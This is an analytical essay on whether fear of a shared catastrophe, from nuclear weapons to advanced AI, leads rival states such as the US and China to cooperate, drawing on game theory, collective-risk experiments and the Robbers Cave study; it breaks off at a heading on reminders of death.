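# Whether fear of a common catastrophe leads rival states to cooperate, and what public awareness contributes

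## The argument and the steps it depends on

Rival states treat each other as likely military opponents and compete for power over many years, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War and the United States and China do now. Many scientists, campaigners and politicians have argued that such states will cooperate once they recognise a danger that could destroy them both, and that an alarmed public gives leaders the will to act. People first made this argument about the atomic bomb in 1945, and in recent years they have made it about artificial intelligence (AI).

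The argument usually concerns an existential threat, meaning one that could end human civilisation or the human species rather than a single state. The broader term "shared threat" covers any danger that would harm both rivals, whether or not both recognise it. One rival can take a danger seriously while the other doubts it. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as fearmongering, and the rotating chairman of Huawei has wondered whether Chinese systems are advanced enough to face the risks that American firms are debating.

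### From the hydrogen bomb to AI

The classic statement of the argument is Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists. (Pugwash is the scientists' movement that grew out of the manifesto.) It began as a BBC radio talk that Russell gave in December 1954, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. The signatories argued that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, that no military step could bring victory any longer, and that the public and many officials still thought only of ruined cities. They wrote that if people understood the peril, there was "hope that they may collectively avert it". They thought people were slow to understand it because "mankind" is an abstract word that they did not connect with their own children. So the signatories asked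 readers to set aside their feelings about communism and think of themselves as members of a species.

The signatories were much less hopeful about treaties. They expected both sides to start making hydrogen bombs as soon as war broke out, whatever they had promised in peacetime, because if only one side had the bombs, it would win. They welcomed an agreement to renounce the weapons, but only as a first step. It might reduce tension, and if each side believed the other had kept it, it might also reduce the fear of a surprise attack.

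The argument's most quoted image comes from President Ronald Reagan, who told the United Nations General Assembly on 21 September 1987 that he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if humanity faced aliens from another world (Reagan Library, 1987). His speechwriters had tried to cut the passage, and Greenewald, in *Ronald Reagan's Own Handwriting Emphasizes Importance of Alien Threat Reference*, describes the handwritten note Reagan used to keep it. The rest of the speech fits the image badly. Reagan immediately asked whether an alien force was not already present, in the form of war itself. He then demanded that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan and accused Moscow of making false accusations about the Persian Gulf. He also announced an agreement that the two countries had reached in principle despite these differences. It became the INF Treaty, which eliminated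 an entire class of their nuclear missiles.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) brought AI prominently into the argument on 30 May 2023. It carried a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors at Chinese universities. The statement makes no claim about rival states, but Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in the release that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same effort. Hinton made the point more directly in remarks reported by MIT Sloan, saying that everyone is "in the same boat" and so ought to be able to cooperate.

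The technology critic Tristan Harris said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), a broadcast about a documentary of that name, that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outgrows "the fear of me losing to you". This requires less than Reagan's image does, because the rivals can still fear each other as long as they fear the common danger more.

### Sufficient, necessary or merely helpful

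These speakers do not all claim the same thing, and the same evidence can sink one claim and leave another standing.

The boldest claim is that shared fear is sufficient for cooperation. Greminger (2026), who heads a security institute in Geneva, comes near it in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, writing that when strategic rivals perceive the same threat, this "may be sufficient" to get them to the negotiating table. The Hong Kong philosopher Brian Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, says that humanity facing such risks "has no choice but to come together", though he is only cautiously hopeful that it will. One clear case of two governments both fearing a catastrophe and still failing to cooperate would refute the strict form of this claim.

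Others hold that rivals will not cooperate without shared fear, though fear may not be enough. WIST (2011), a collection of quotations, quotes Einstein in November 1945 as hoping that the atomic bomb would intimidate humanity into ordering its international affairs, which "without the pressure of fear, undoubtedly would not happen". The words appeared in an Atlantic Monthly article that the journalist Raymond Swing ghost-wrote, according to TIME's *Einstein on Politics*. In Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a Fudan University scholar similarly calls a shared interest in preventing annihilation an important prerequisite of Cold War arms control. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the company Gladstone AI, are close to this view too. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they told the podcast host Liron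 Shapira that they expect a rogue AI incident with a death toll to bring Trump and Xi together, but that the technology for checking a deal does not yet exist. A substantial agreement between rivals who felt no such fear would refute the claim that fear is necessary.

The most modest claim is that shared fear makes rival states more likely to cooperate. No single case can refute this. Testing it requires comparing many cases, including those in which nobody was afraid. It also requires care about causes, since a crisis that frightens two governments may also change their interests in other ways. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by Greminger's own institute, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, states that "Shared anxiety is not a policy" and argues that states almost always begin with narrow, practical steps to reduce a risk.

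It matters for all of these claims whether states fear a rival's weapons or a catastrophe that would strike both sides, although the same bomb can cause both fears. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Einstein warned the next year that if Washington hoped its bombs would frighten the Soviet Union into accepting such control, the fear would only heighten antagonism.

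### The four links

Between a common danger and a signed agreement lie four causal links.

One step is that the danger has to change what each state gains from restraint. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Mark Brakel (2024) argues that the danger from AI does this, because if there is some probability that an American race to build very powerful AI would kill everyone, including Americans, then limits agreed with China may serve the American national interest better than winning. The argument doesn't require goodwill towards China, but it does require American leaders to believe that the probability is real and large enough to outweigh the risk of Chinese dominance.

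The argument also assumes that fear softens hostility, so that people who saw the rival as an enemy begin to see fellow victims. The Manifesto's closing appeal, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest", depends on this. The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* counts the text's appeal to a kind of species consciousness among its perceptive features.

Public concern must then reach the government. At this step, people often confuse public awareness, salience and political will. Public awareness is how many people know of a danger and believe it is real. Salience is how high they rank it among the issues that decide their votes and actions. A poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023 found that 61% of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future. That figure measures awareness, and it could be that high even if hardly anyone voted on the issue. Political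 will is leaders' willingness to accept political damage for a policy, such as being accused of helping the rival. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that when Democratic lawmakers asked for quick legislation on AI safeguards, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that rushed rules would lose the race to China.

Campaigners hope that a shock can raise awareness and salience together. In a conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, Aza Raskin said the world needs "a Day After for AI", referring to the 1983 television film about nuclear war, so that people everywhere feel the same thing at the same time. The same conversation includes an acknowledgement that the film was not a complete solution.

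Last, the governments have to agree. An arms agreement is a commitment between states to limit, ban or manage weapons or dangerous technologies. Verification is how each party checks that the others comply, using satellites, inspectors, seals and exchanges of data. Two governments can both want a limit and still fail to agree on one because neither can tell whether the other is cheating. The Harris brothers expect this problem after their imagined disaster.

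Some links are more necessary than others. Leaders can make a deal with an enemy they still detest, as Reagan's speech suggests, and officials frightened by their own experts can act before the public notices anything. But incentives and the agreement itself both seem necessary.

### Outside dangers, by-products and wanted capabilities

How hard the links are to complete depends heavily on where the danger comes from.

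An asteroid on course for the Earth is an external threat, like Reagan's aliens. Neither rival caused it or would gain from its impact, so both want it deflected, though they might quarrel over who should pay.

Ozone loss was an unwanted by-product of refrigerators and spray cans, which released chemicals that thinned the layer of the atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments wanted cheap cooling, and a substitute chemical could supply that. Each government still had some temptation to let others bear the cost of the change, but a country that gave up the old chemicals did not make itself vulnerable to attack.

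Cooperation is harder when the danger comes from a capability that the rivals themselves want, as with nuclear weapons and advanced AI. The signatories of the Manifesto wrote that no step could any longer give either side military victory, but also that a side which alone had hydrogen bombs would inevitably win. Both can be true, because the weapon threatens everyone when both sides have it but offers victory to a side that has it alone. A state that holds back therefore risks both losing a benefit and facing an armed rival unarmed.

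American politicians already talk about AI in this way. CBS News reports that President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" and declared that whoever wins AI wins, and that Senator Ted Cruz has said that if there are to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Cruz treats the danger as a reason to get there first, rather than denying it. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* sets out the resulting objection that even if a pause were feasible, it would not last, because the United States and China each desperately fear falling behind.

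Precaution can make this worse through the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response. The Fudan scholar in Global Times describes a spiral in which American restrictions lead China to build up its own technology and defences, Washington takes the build-up for a new threat, and it adds more restrictions. The scholar blames Washington, but the spiral would work the same way whoever started it.

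AI could be closer to the easier cases because a system that escaped human control might harm its owner first, whereas a hydrogen bomb does what its owner intends. Hinton expects governments to collaborate on preventing an AI takeover, which none of them wants, but not on autonomous weapons, which the major arms suppliers want. If every government were certain that a given system would harm its makers, that system would be a common threat, like an asteroid. Nobody is certain of this, and while the odds are in dispute, a government can hope to get the power without the disaster. That hope is also a reason to be wary of precedents. Greminger lists ozone depletion, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation as threats that states with opposed world views have tackled together, but success with ozone is weak evidence about a technology that both sides expect to decide their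 rivalry.

### What would count as cooperation

The claim is far easier to satisfy with modest forms of "cooperation" than with demanding ones. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) distinguishes arms control from confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. The simplest example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Neither side gave up a weapon for it, yet the United States used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went a little further and was meant to stop encounters between the two navies from turning into crises. Exchanges of information about armed forces, such as those under the Vienna Document of 2011,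 go further still. States can easily leave these arrangements, and Russia announced in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that it would stop sharing the information.

Limits on the weapons themselves rank higher. They may rest on promises alone, like the pledges not to use hydrogen bombs, which Russell and Einstein expected to break down in wartime. They may also include verification, as in New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, provided for on-site inspections, and expired in February 2026.

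Anyone testing the argument must first choose a point on this scale. Greminger's claim is about getting rivals to talk, so talks are enough to confirm it. The US–China dialogue on AI announced in September 2026 would count, although War on the Rocks notes that it includes no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. Tristan Harris claims that the race itself changes, which would require the two countries to limit what they build. A limit on AI would need close checking, partly because the same systems have civilian and military uses. Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI, First Prevent Cold War* argues that effective international rules would require intrusive monitoring and regular revision, and that both are much harder to arrange in a cold-war atmosphere. Hostility between the rivals is therefore the greatest obstacle to the agreements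 that would most reduce the danger.

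## How a common danger changes what each rival gains from restraint

Game theorists often describe arms races with two games. In both, two states decide separately whether to hold back or race, and what each gets depends on both decisions. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a stag hunt, each state does best by making the same choice it expects the other to make. The name comes from a story in which hunters can bring down a stag only together, but any one of them could leave and catch a hare alone.

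Two states in a stag hunt can reach restraint by convincing each other that they will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a state that is sure of its rival's restraint still gains by racing. People who expect a common danger to bring rivals together are in effect claiming that the danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, or into a game in which restraint is even easier to reach.

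### How large the danger has to be

Suppose two rival states must each choose whether to race or hold back, and no catastrophe threatens. The payoffs here are invented. If both states hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back.

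We can now add a catastrophe that would lower each state's payoff by C = 100. Its probability is zero if both states hold back, q if one races and r if both race. Racing alone is now worth 4 − qC on average, and mutual racing is worth 2 − rC. Holding back alone is worth 1 − qC, because the catastrophe also strikes the cautious state.

Against a rival that holds back, a state gets 3 from restraint and 4 − qC from racing. Restraint is the best reply when

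qC ≥ 1.

Against a rival that races, it gets 1 − qC from restraint and 2 − rC from racing. Restraint is the best reply when

(r − q)C ≥ 1.

If its rival races, a state already faces the probability q of catastrophe whatever it does, so only the danger its own racing would add affects its choice. The table gives each state's average payoff for four levels of danger.

| Outcome for one state | No catastrophe | q = 0.5%, r = 0.6% | q = 2%, r = 2.5% | q = 2%, r = 3.5% |
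| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.4 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint always best |

If the probability of catastrophe is 0.5% when one state races and 0.6% when both do, racing alone beats mutual restraint by 3.5 to 3, and joining a race beats standing aside by 1.4 to 0.5. Both governments can believe in the danger, regret it and race anyway. At 2% and 2.5%, a state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, but it would still race if its rival did. At 2% and 3.5%, it does better by holding back whatever its rival does. These last two cases differ only in how much danger the second racer adds.

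How much a second racer adds to the risk depends on the technology. If two AI programmes carried independent risks of 2% each, the chance that at least one went wrong would be 3.96%, and restraint would be each state's best choice whatever its rival did. If both programmes risked setting off the same hazard, so that one racer created most of the risk by itself, r would be close to q and the states would be in a stag hunt.

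A worse catastrophe lowers the probabilities required. With C = 10,000, a one-in-10,000 danger from a lone racer is enough to make restraint the best reply to restraint. Brakel's case for limits on AI agreed with China, described above, relies on this arithmetic. But if r equals q, no value of C makes restraint the best reply to a racing rival, because the catastrophe is equally likely either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) similarly. Each side compares coming first with coming second. Because the catastrophe would strike it in both cases, the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice, and both sides race however terrible the catastrophe is. In the payoff example, the catastrophe has no effect on the choice only when the rival is going to race anyway.

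Other papers on AI assign different payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly all intellectual work, as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. It argues that the race is so dangerous that each state would rather both held back than race alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes the payoffs, arguing that winning may be worth less than advocates of racing think and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The disagreement is about the size of q, r and the prize, and nobody can measure any of them for AI.

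Even in theory, a larger danger does not guarantee cooperation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms that continually choose how fast to advance. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone), and firms that start level cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. At intermediate hazards, racing and a joint slowdown are both equilibria. A higher hazard, faster safety research and more patient firms all make the slowdown easier to sustain.

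### Why both sides must recognise the danger

Whether states in a stag hunt hold back depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 2% if one state races and 2.5% if both do. A state that holds back then gains 1 if its rival does the same (3 instead of 2) and loses 0.5 if the rival races (−1 instead of −0.5), so it should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the rival will. Closer to the boundary of the stag hunt, it needs more confidence. With probabilities of 1.1% and 1.2%, it would have to be 90% sure that the rival will hold back.

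Now suppose a worried government believes the probabilities are 2% and 2.5%, while its doubtful rival believes they are 0.5% and 0.6%. The rival thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. The worried government expects this, and by its own estimates it does better to join the race (−0.5) than to stand aside (−1). It therefore races too, even though it believes the danger is real.

Both governments can also end up racing when both are worried. If the doubting government privately accepts the higher estimate but its rival doesn't find out, the rival still expects it to race and so races. The former doubter foresees this and races as well. To avoid this, each government must recognise the danger and be fairly confident that the other recognises it and knows this confidence is mutual. Warnings alone may not create that confidence, since a government can suspect that its rival is exaggerating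 a danger to slow it down.

A state that is alarmed when its rival is not can also be left exposed. If it believes the probabilities are 2% and 3.5%, it holds back no matter what its rival does. A rival that believes they are 0.5% and 0.6% then races alone and expects a payoff of 3.5, more than it would get from mutual restraint.

### Relative gains, cheating and verification

So far each state has cared only about its own payoff. Rival states also care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with each other, because wealth or technology that the rival acquires today may become military power tomorrow. The example can include this by subtracting a fraction k of the rival's payoff from the state's own. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint only when

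qC ≥ (1 + 2k) / (1 − k).

With k = 0, the danger from racing alone must reach 1% to deter a state, as before. This threshold rises to 2% with k = 0.25 and 4% with k = 0.5. A state with k = 1 cares only about the gap between itself and its rival. A loss of 100 on each side leaves that gap unchanged, so no common catastrophe will deter it. The same danger can therefore produce a stag hunt between two states that are mildly suspicious of each other and a prisoner's dilemma between bitter rivals.

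States would fear being cheated even if neither cared about relative gains. With q = 0.5% and r = 0.6%, a state that keeps an agreement while its rival secretly races gets 0.5 instead of the promised 3. Verification can deter cheating. If inspectors detect it with probability d, early enough for the other state to catch up, a detected cheat ends up in a mutual race. With no catastrophe in prospect, cheating is then worth 4 − 2d on average, which is no better than keeping the agreement once d reaches 50%. With the values of q and r above, cheating is worth 3.5 − 2.1d, and a detection rate of about 24% is enough. A danger too small to remove the temptation to cheat can therefore still make an agreement easier to enforce. This assumes that a state can catch up after detecting cheating, which may be false of a technology in which a few months' lead decides the outcome.

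In a stag hunt, a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, so inspections serve mainly to reassure, but they are still important. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that, when risk is high, want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't reliably observe whether their rivals have stopped, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping its rivals will give up first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result from Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

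### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters have studied versions of this problem with real money. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), each player in a group of six started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept their remaining money, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

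A player whose group meets the target by sharing the cost equally ends with €20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player can expect €36 when the probability of loss is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%. So meeting the target clearly pays only at 90%, where equal sharing leaves each player with five times what they could expect from contributing nothing. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later experiment that used the same design as its baseline, reports that most groups in the original experiment missed the target, and that even at 90% only about half reached it.

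That failure fits a game with more than one equilibrium. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* reduces the game to two players who each decide once. Below a certain risk of loss, each player strictly prefers to give nothing. Above that risk, there are several equilibria, including one in which both players still give nothing.

People do better in some later versions. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes two experiments in Spain in which groups of six played one round a day for 28 days. Each player received 100 points a round, and the group had to contribute 300 points in total to avoid the risk of losing that round's earnings. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* reports that, before the pandemic, players contributed an average of about 51 points when the risk of loss was 90% and about 48 when it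 was 60%. The difference is small, but groups needed an average of 50 points per player to reach the target. The researchers also expected Covid-19, as a real shared disaster, to make people more cooperative. Average contributions rose from 49.6 before it arrived to 50.4 afterwards, a change that could easily be chance. This is only weak evidence against their expectation, because contributions were already so close to the target that they had little room to rise.

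Communication seems to help too. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested groups of 3, 7 and 11 people in a game much like Milinski's and found that even a minimal exchange of moods and expectations improved the results.

All these players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. Suppose ten countries must together cut emissions by 100 units to avert a disaster. Each unit costs the country that cuts it 1, and missing the target costs every country 15. If the other nine have cut 90 units, the last country will cut the remaining 10, because spending 10 saves it 15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150 units. Each extra unit then lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 1.5 to the ten countries together but only 0.15 to the country that spends 1 to cut it. No country gains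 by cutting, even though all would benefit if all cut, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. They get out of it only if scientists can narrow the range to 15 units or less. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be has no such effect here, because a loss equally likely to be 10 or 20 still averages 15.

When the threshold for catastrophe is known, the economist Scott Barrett wrote, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because a country that falls short brings the catastrophe on itself. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg calculated how much uncertainty about the threshold would make cooperation fail. In their laboratory test, players' behaviour changed sharply around that level, as predicted. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews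 this and similar work, reports that groups coordinate well when they know the threshold and that catastrophe is "all but guaranteed" when they do not, although people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Advanced AI looks like the uncertain case, since nobody knows at what level of capability a system would escape control.

The success rates in these games almost certainly don't carry over to states. The students risk only tens of euros, and the money one player keeps gives that player no power over the others, so the games leave out relative gains. Most of the games also have more than two players, which should make coordination harder than it would be for Washington and Beijing. Governments have advisers, years to negotiate and ways to monitor each other that the players lack.

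Leaders also answer to other people. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) had representatives play the collective-risk game for groups whose members could re-elect them or vote them out. The voters favoured representatives who used extortion, a strategy that pushes others to cooperate while the extortioner takes the larger share. The differences between conditions follow from the incentives, so they are more likely to hold for states than the success rates are. If people with no history of enmity often fail to coordinate when the danger is obvious and the target is known, a common danger alone is unlikely to make rival states cooperate.

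### Racing with more or less care

Most states in a technology race are choosing how careful to be, rather than whether to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the losers, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

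Enmity in this model, e, measures how bad losing to a rival would be compared with disaster, so it depends on both hostility and fear of the catastrophe. If a government comes to think that disaster would be far worse than losing, e falls and so does the risk. Tristan Harris hopes for such a shift. Raising μ, which makes skill count for more relative to corner-cutting, also lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it. If none of n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

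Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, so the danger is high only when a weak team wins, which requires all the teams to be weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, it accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

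Public knowledge of capabilities can therefore be more dangerous than private knowledge. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give a disaster risk of 33% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows its rival's. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is instead 56% with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge. More information about rivals raises the danger when enmity is high or skill counts for much more than risk-taking, but can lower it when enmity and the relative importance of skill are both low.

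Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argued that this model overstates the importance of small leads, because the team with the highest score always wins. They added luck, with a parameter for decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. It is safer in less decisive ones because states that see a wide gap compete less, and states that are close have less to gain from cutting corners. They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take less care, because each bears the whole disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

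Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet long-range missiles without showing how many he had. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, a public demonstration by a rival that was only slightly ahead, also started a race. These cases fit the theory, but a handful of cases chosen as illustrations can't test it.

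Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the Manhattan Project bears more directly on common danger. The physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, and the project went ahead, though some worry remained until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the haste partly to uncertainty about German progress. That uncertainty explains the early years better than the July 1945 test, which took place two months after Germany surrendered.

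According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind won't use a risky technology before it has caught up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. *The IAEA Solution* proposes that the laggard give up one dangerous technology in return for the leader sharing other discoveries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works roughly this way, offering help with civilian nuclear power to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

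Not every model treats the danger as shared by all developers. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a setback strikes only the developer that ignored safety precautions. A state that believed this about AI would have a selfish reason to be careful but no reason to want its rival to be careful, and it might welcome the rival's accident.

The findings on information complicate verification. Inspectors who check that a rival is keeping a limit may also learn how advanced the rival is, and in a close and decisive race that knowledge could make both sides more reckless if the agreement broke down. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy interferes with the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

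## Whether fear makes people set aside hostility to a rival group

Models of racing treat the enmity between two sides as a fixed number, but campaigners who ask people to remember their humanity think a common danger will reduce that enmity. For this to happen, people must perceive the danger, it must make them afraid rather than angry or numb, and the fear must change how they see the other side. Psychologists have mostly tested these steps one at a time.

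### The boys at Robbers Cave

The best-known evidence comes from a 1954 experiment at a summer camp in Oklahoma. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team took about twenty boys, aged eleven and twelve, to Robbers Cave State Park for three weeks. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave*, the researchers saw the campers as a small-scale model of unrest in the world. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954) report in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* that the boys came from stable, middle-class families in the same city and had never met. The boys did not know the camp was an experiment.

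Staff first kept two groups apart so that each could develop its own leaders and habits. The groups called themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The researchers then had them compete in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag, the groups raided each other's cabins, and soon neither wanted anything to do with the other.

The researchers then tried to undo the hostility. They first held seven meetings at which the groups did something pleasant side by side, such as eating, watching films or setting off firecrackers. These meetings didn't help. At one lunch the boys threw rolls and mashed potatoes at each other for about ten minutes.

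So the researchers turned to "superordinate goals", which both groups badly want and neither can reach alone. They secretly cut off the camp's drinking water, mentioned that vandals had damaged the system in the past, and announced that they needed about 25 people to find the fault. Both groups volunteered. The boys found that the tank was nearly full but its tap was blocked, and Rattlers and Eagles took turns trying to clear it until a staff member finished the job. Sherif and colleagues describe boys lending each other knives and Rattlers letting the thirstier Eagles drink first, but at supper that evening the two groups were throwing food again.

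In further joint tasks, the groups pooled their money to rent a film and worked together to start a truck that was supposed to fetch their lunch. Hostility did decline over the whole series of tasks. Sherif reports in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that the share of friendship choices that went to boys on the other side rose from almost none to 23% in one group and to 36% in the other. The harshest ratings, such as that all of the other side were "stinkers", fell from 21% of all ratings to 1.5% in one group and from 36.5% to 6% in the other.

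The water shortage, the part of the study that most resembles a common danger, got the groups to cooperate for an afternoon but hardly changed their attitudes. If states behave similarly, one frightening accident might lead two rivals to deal with it together but leave them as hostile as before.

Robbers Cave is also a weaker test of fear than its reputation suggests. The boys were thirsty in one task and wanted to see a film in another, and neither task depended on fear. In each task, the two groups needed each other's help. Sherif reports that uniting groups against a common enemy worked at an earlier camp in 1949, but he chose not to repeat it in 1954 because bringing some groups together against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run. His account therefore supports a common-enemy effect, but only when there is someone outside to oppose.

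The result is even harder to apply to states because the boys cooperated after the tournament had ended, when there was no longer a prize that only one group could win. Sherif and colleagues concluded that what mattered most was whether the groups' goals conflicted. Washington and Beijing would have to cooperate against the dangers of AI while still competing over AI.

The psychologist Gina Perry later went through the records and tracked down some of the former campers. Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, found that the staff had supplied the matches for burning flags, manipulated scores to keep the contest close, and let the Eagles win because they feared that the homesick boys would otherwise want to leave. The staff had also picked boys who were good at sports, expecting them to be more competitive.

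A camp in 1953 had gone badly wrong for the researchers. Boys who had already made friends resented being separated. When one team congratulated the other on its sportsmanship, a counsellor called them soft. Some staff pulled down a tent, hoping one team would blame the other. Both teams ended up accusing the staff of favouritism, and a boy found a notebook of observations about the boys. Perry cites the psychologist Michael Billig's point that these experiments involved three groups: the two teams and the adults who ran the camps.

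Perry's findings most weaken the idea that ordinary boys will become enemies as soon as they compete, but they also weaken the claim about shared goals. The same adults who had stirred up the conflict decided when it should end, and rival states have no such authority above them. The study also had no comparison camp in which the tournament ended and no joint tasks followed, so some of the improvement could have come from time passing and the competition being over. The food fights after the tournament suggest that this was not enough by itself.

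### Coming to see one larger group

Sherif thought hostility faded because the groups came to depend on each other. Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio later proposed a psychological explanation, the common ingroup identity model. People tend to favour members of their own group, so they should also favour former outsiders once they see them as part of a larger shared group. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto's appeal to people as members of a species relies on the same idea.

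Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989) tested whether people become less biased when they stop seeing themselves as two groups in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*. They formed groups of three in a laboratory and brought pairs of groups together. They encouraged some pairs to see themselves as one group of six, others as two groups, and others as six separate individuals. People who saw one group or six individuals showed less bias than people who saw two groups. Seeing one group reduced bias by making people like the former outsiders more, while seeing separate individuals reduced it by making people like their own former teammates less.

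Those groups had only just formed and faced no danger. Dovidio and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective and Prejudice*, tested something closer to a common threat. They had white Americans read about a terrorist threat aimed either at all Americans or only at white Americans. Participants who read that all Americans were targets expressed less prejudice against black people.

The experiment supports the theory, but its conditions were more favorable than those between rival states. White and black Americans already belonged to one country before the threat, and the threat came from outside it. Reagan's aliens would likewise come from outside humanity, but nuclear weapons and AI come from people. A common danger also does not determine which larger group people will think of. Americans who fear Chinese AI could feel closer to Europeans and no closer to the Chinese.

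### Reminders of death

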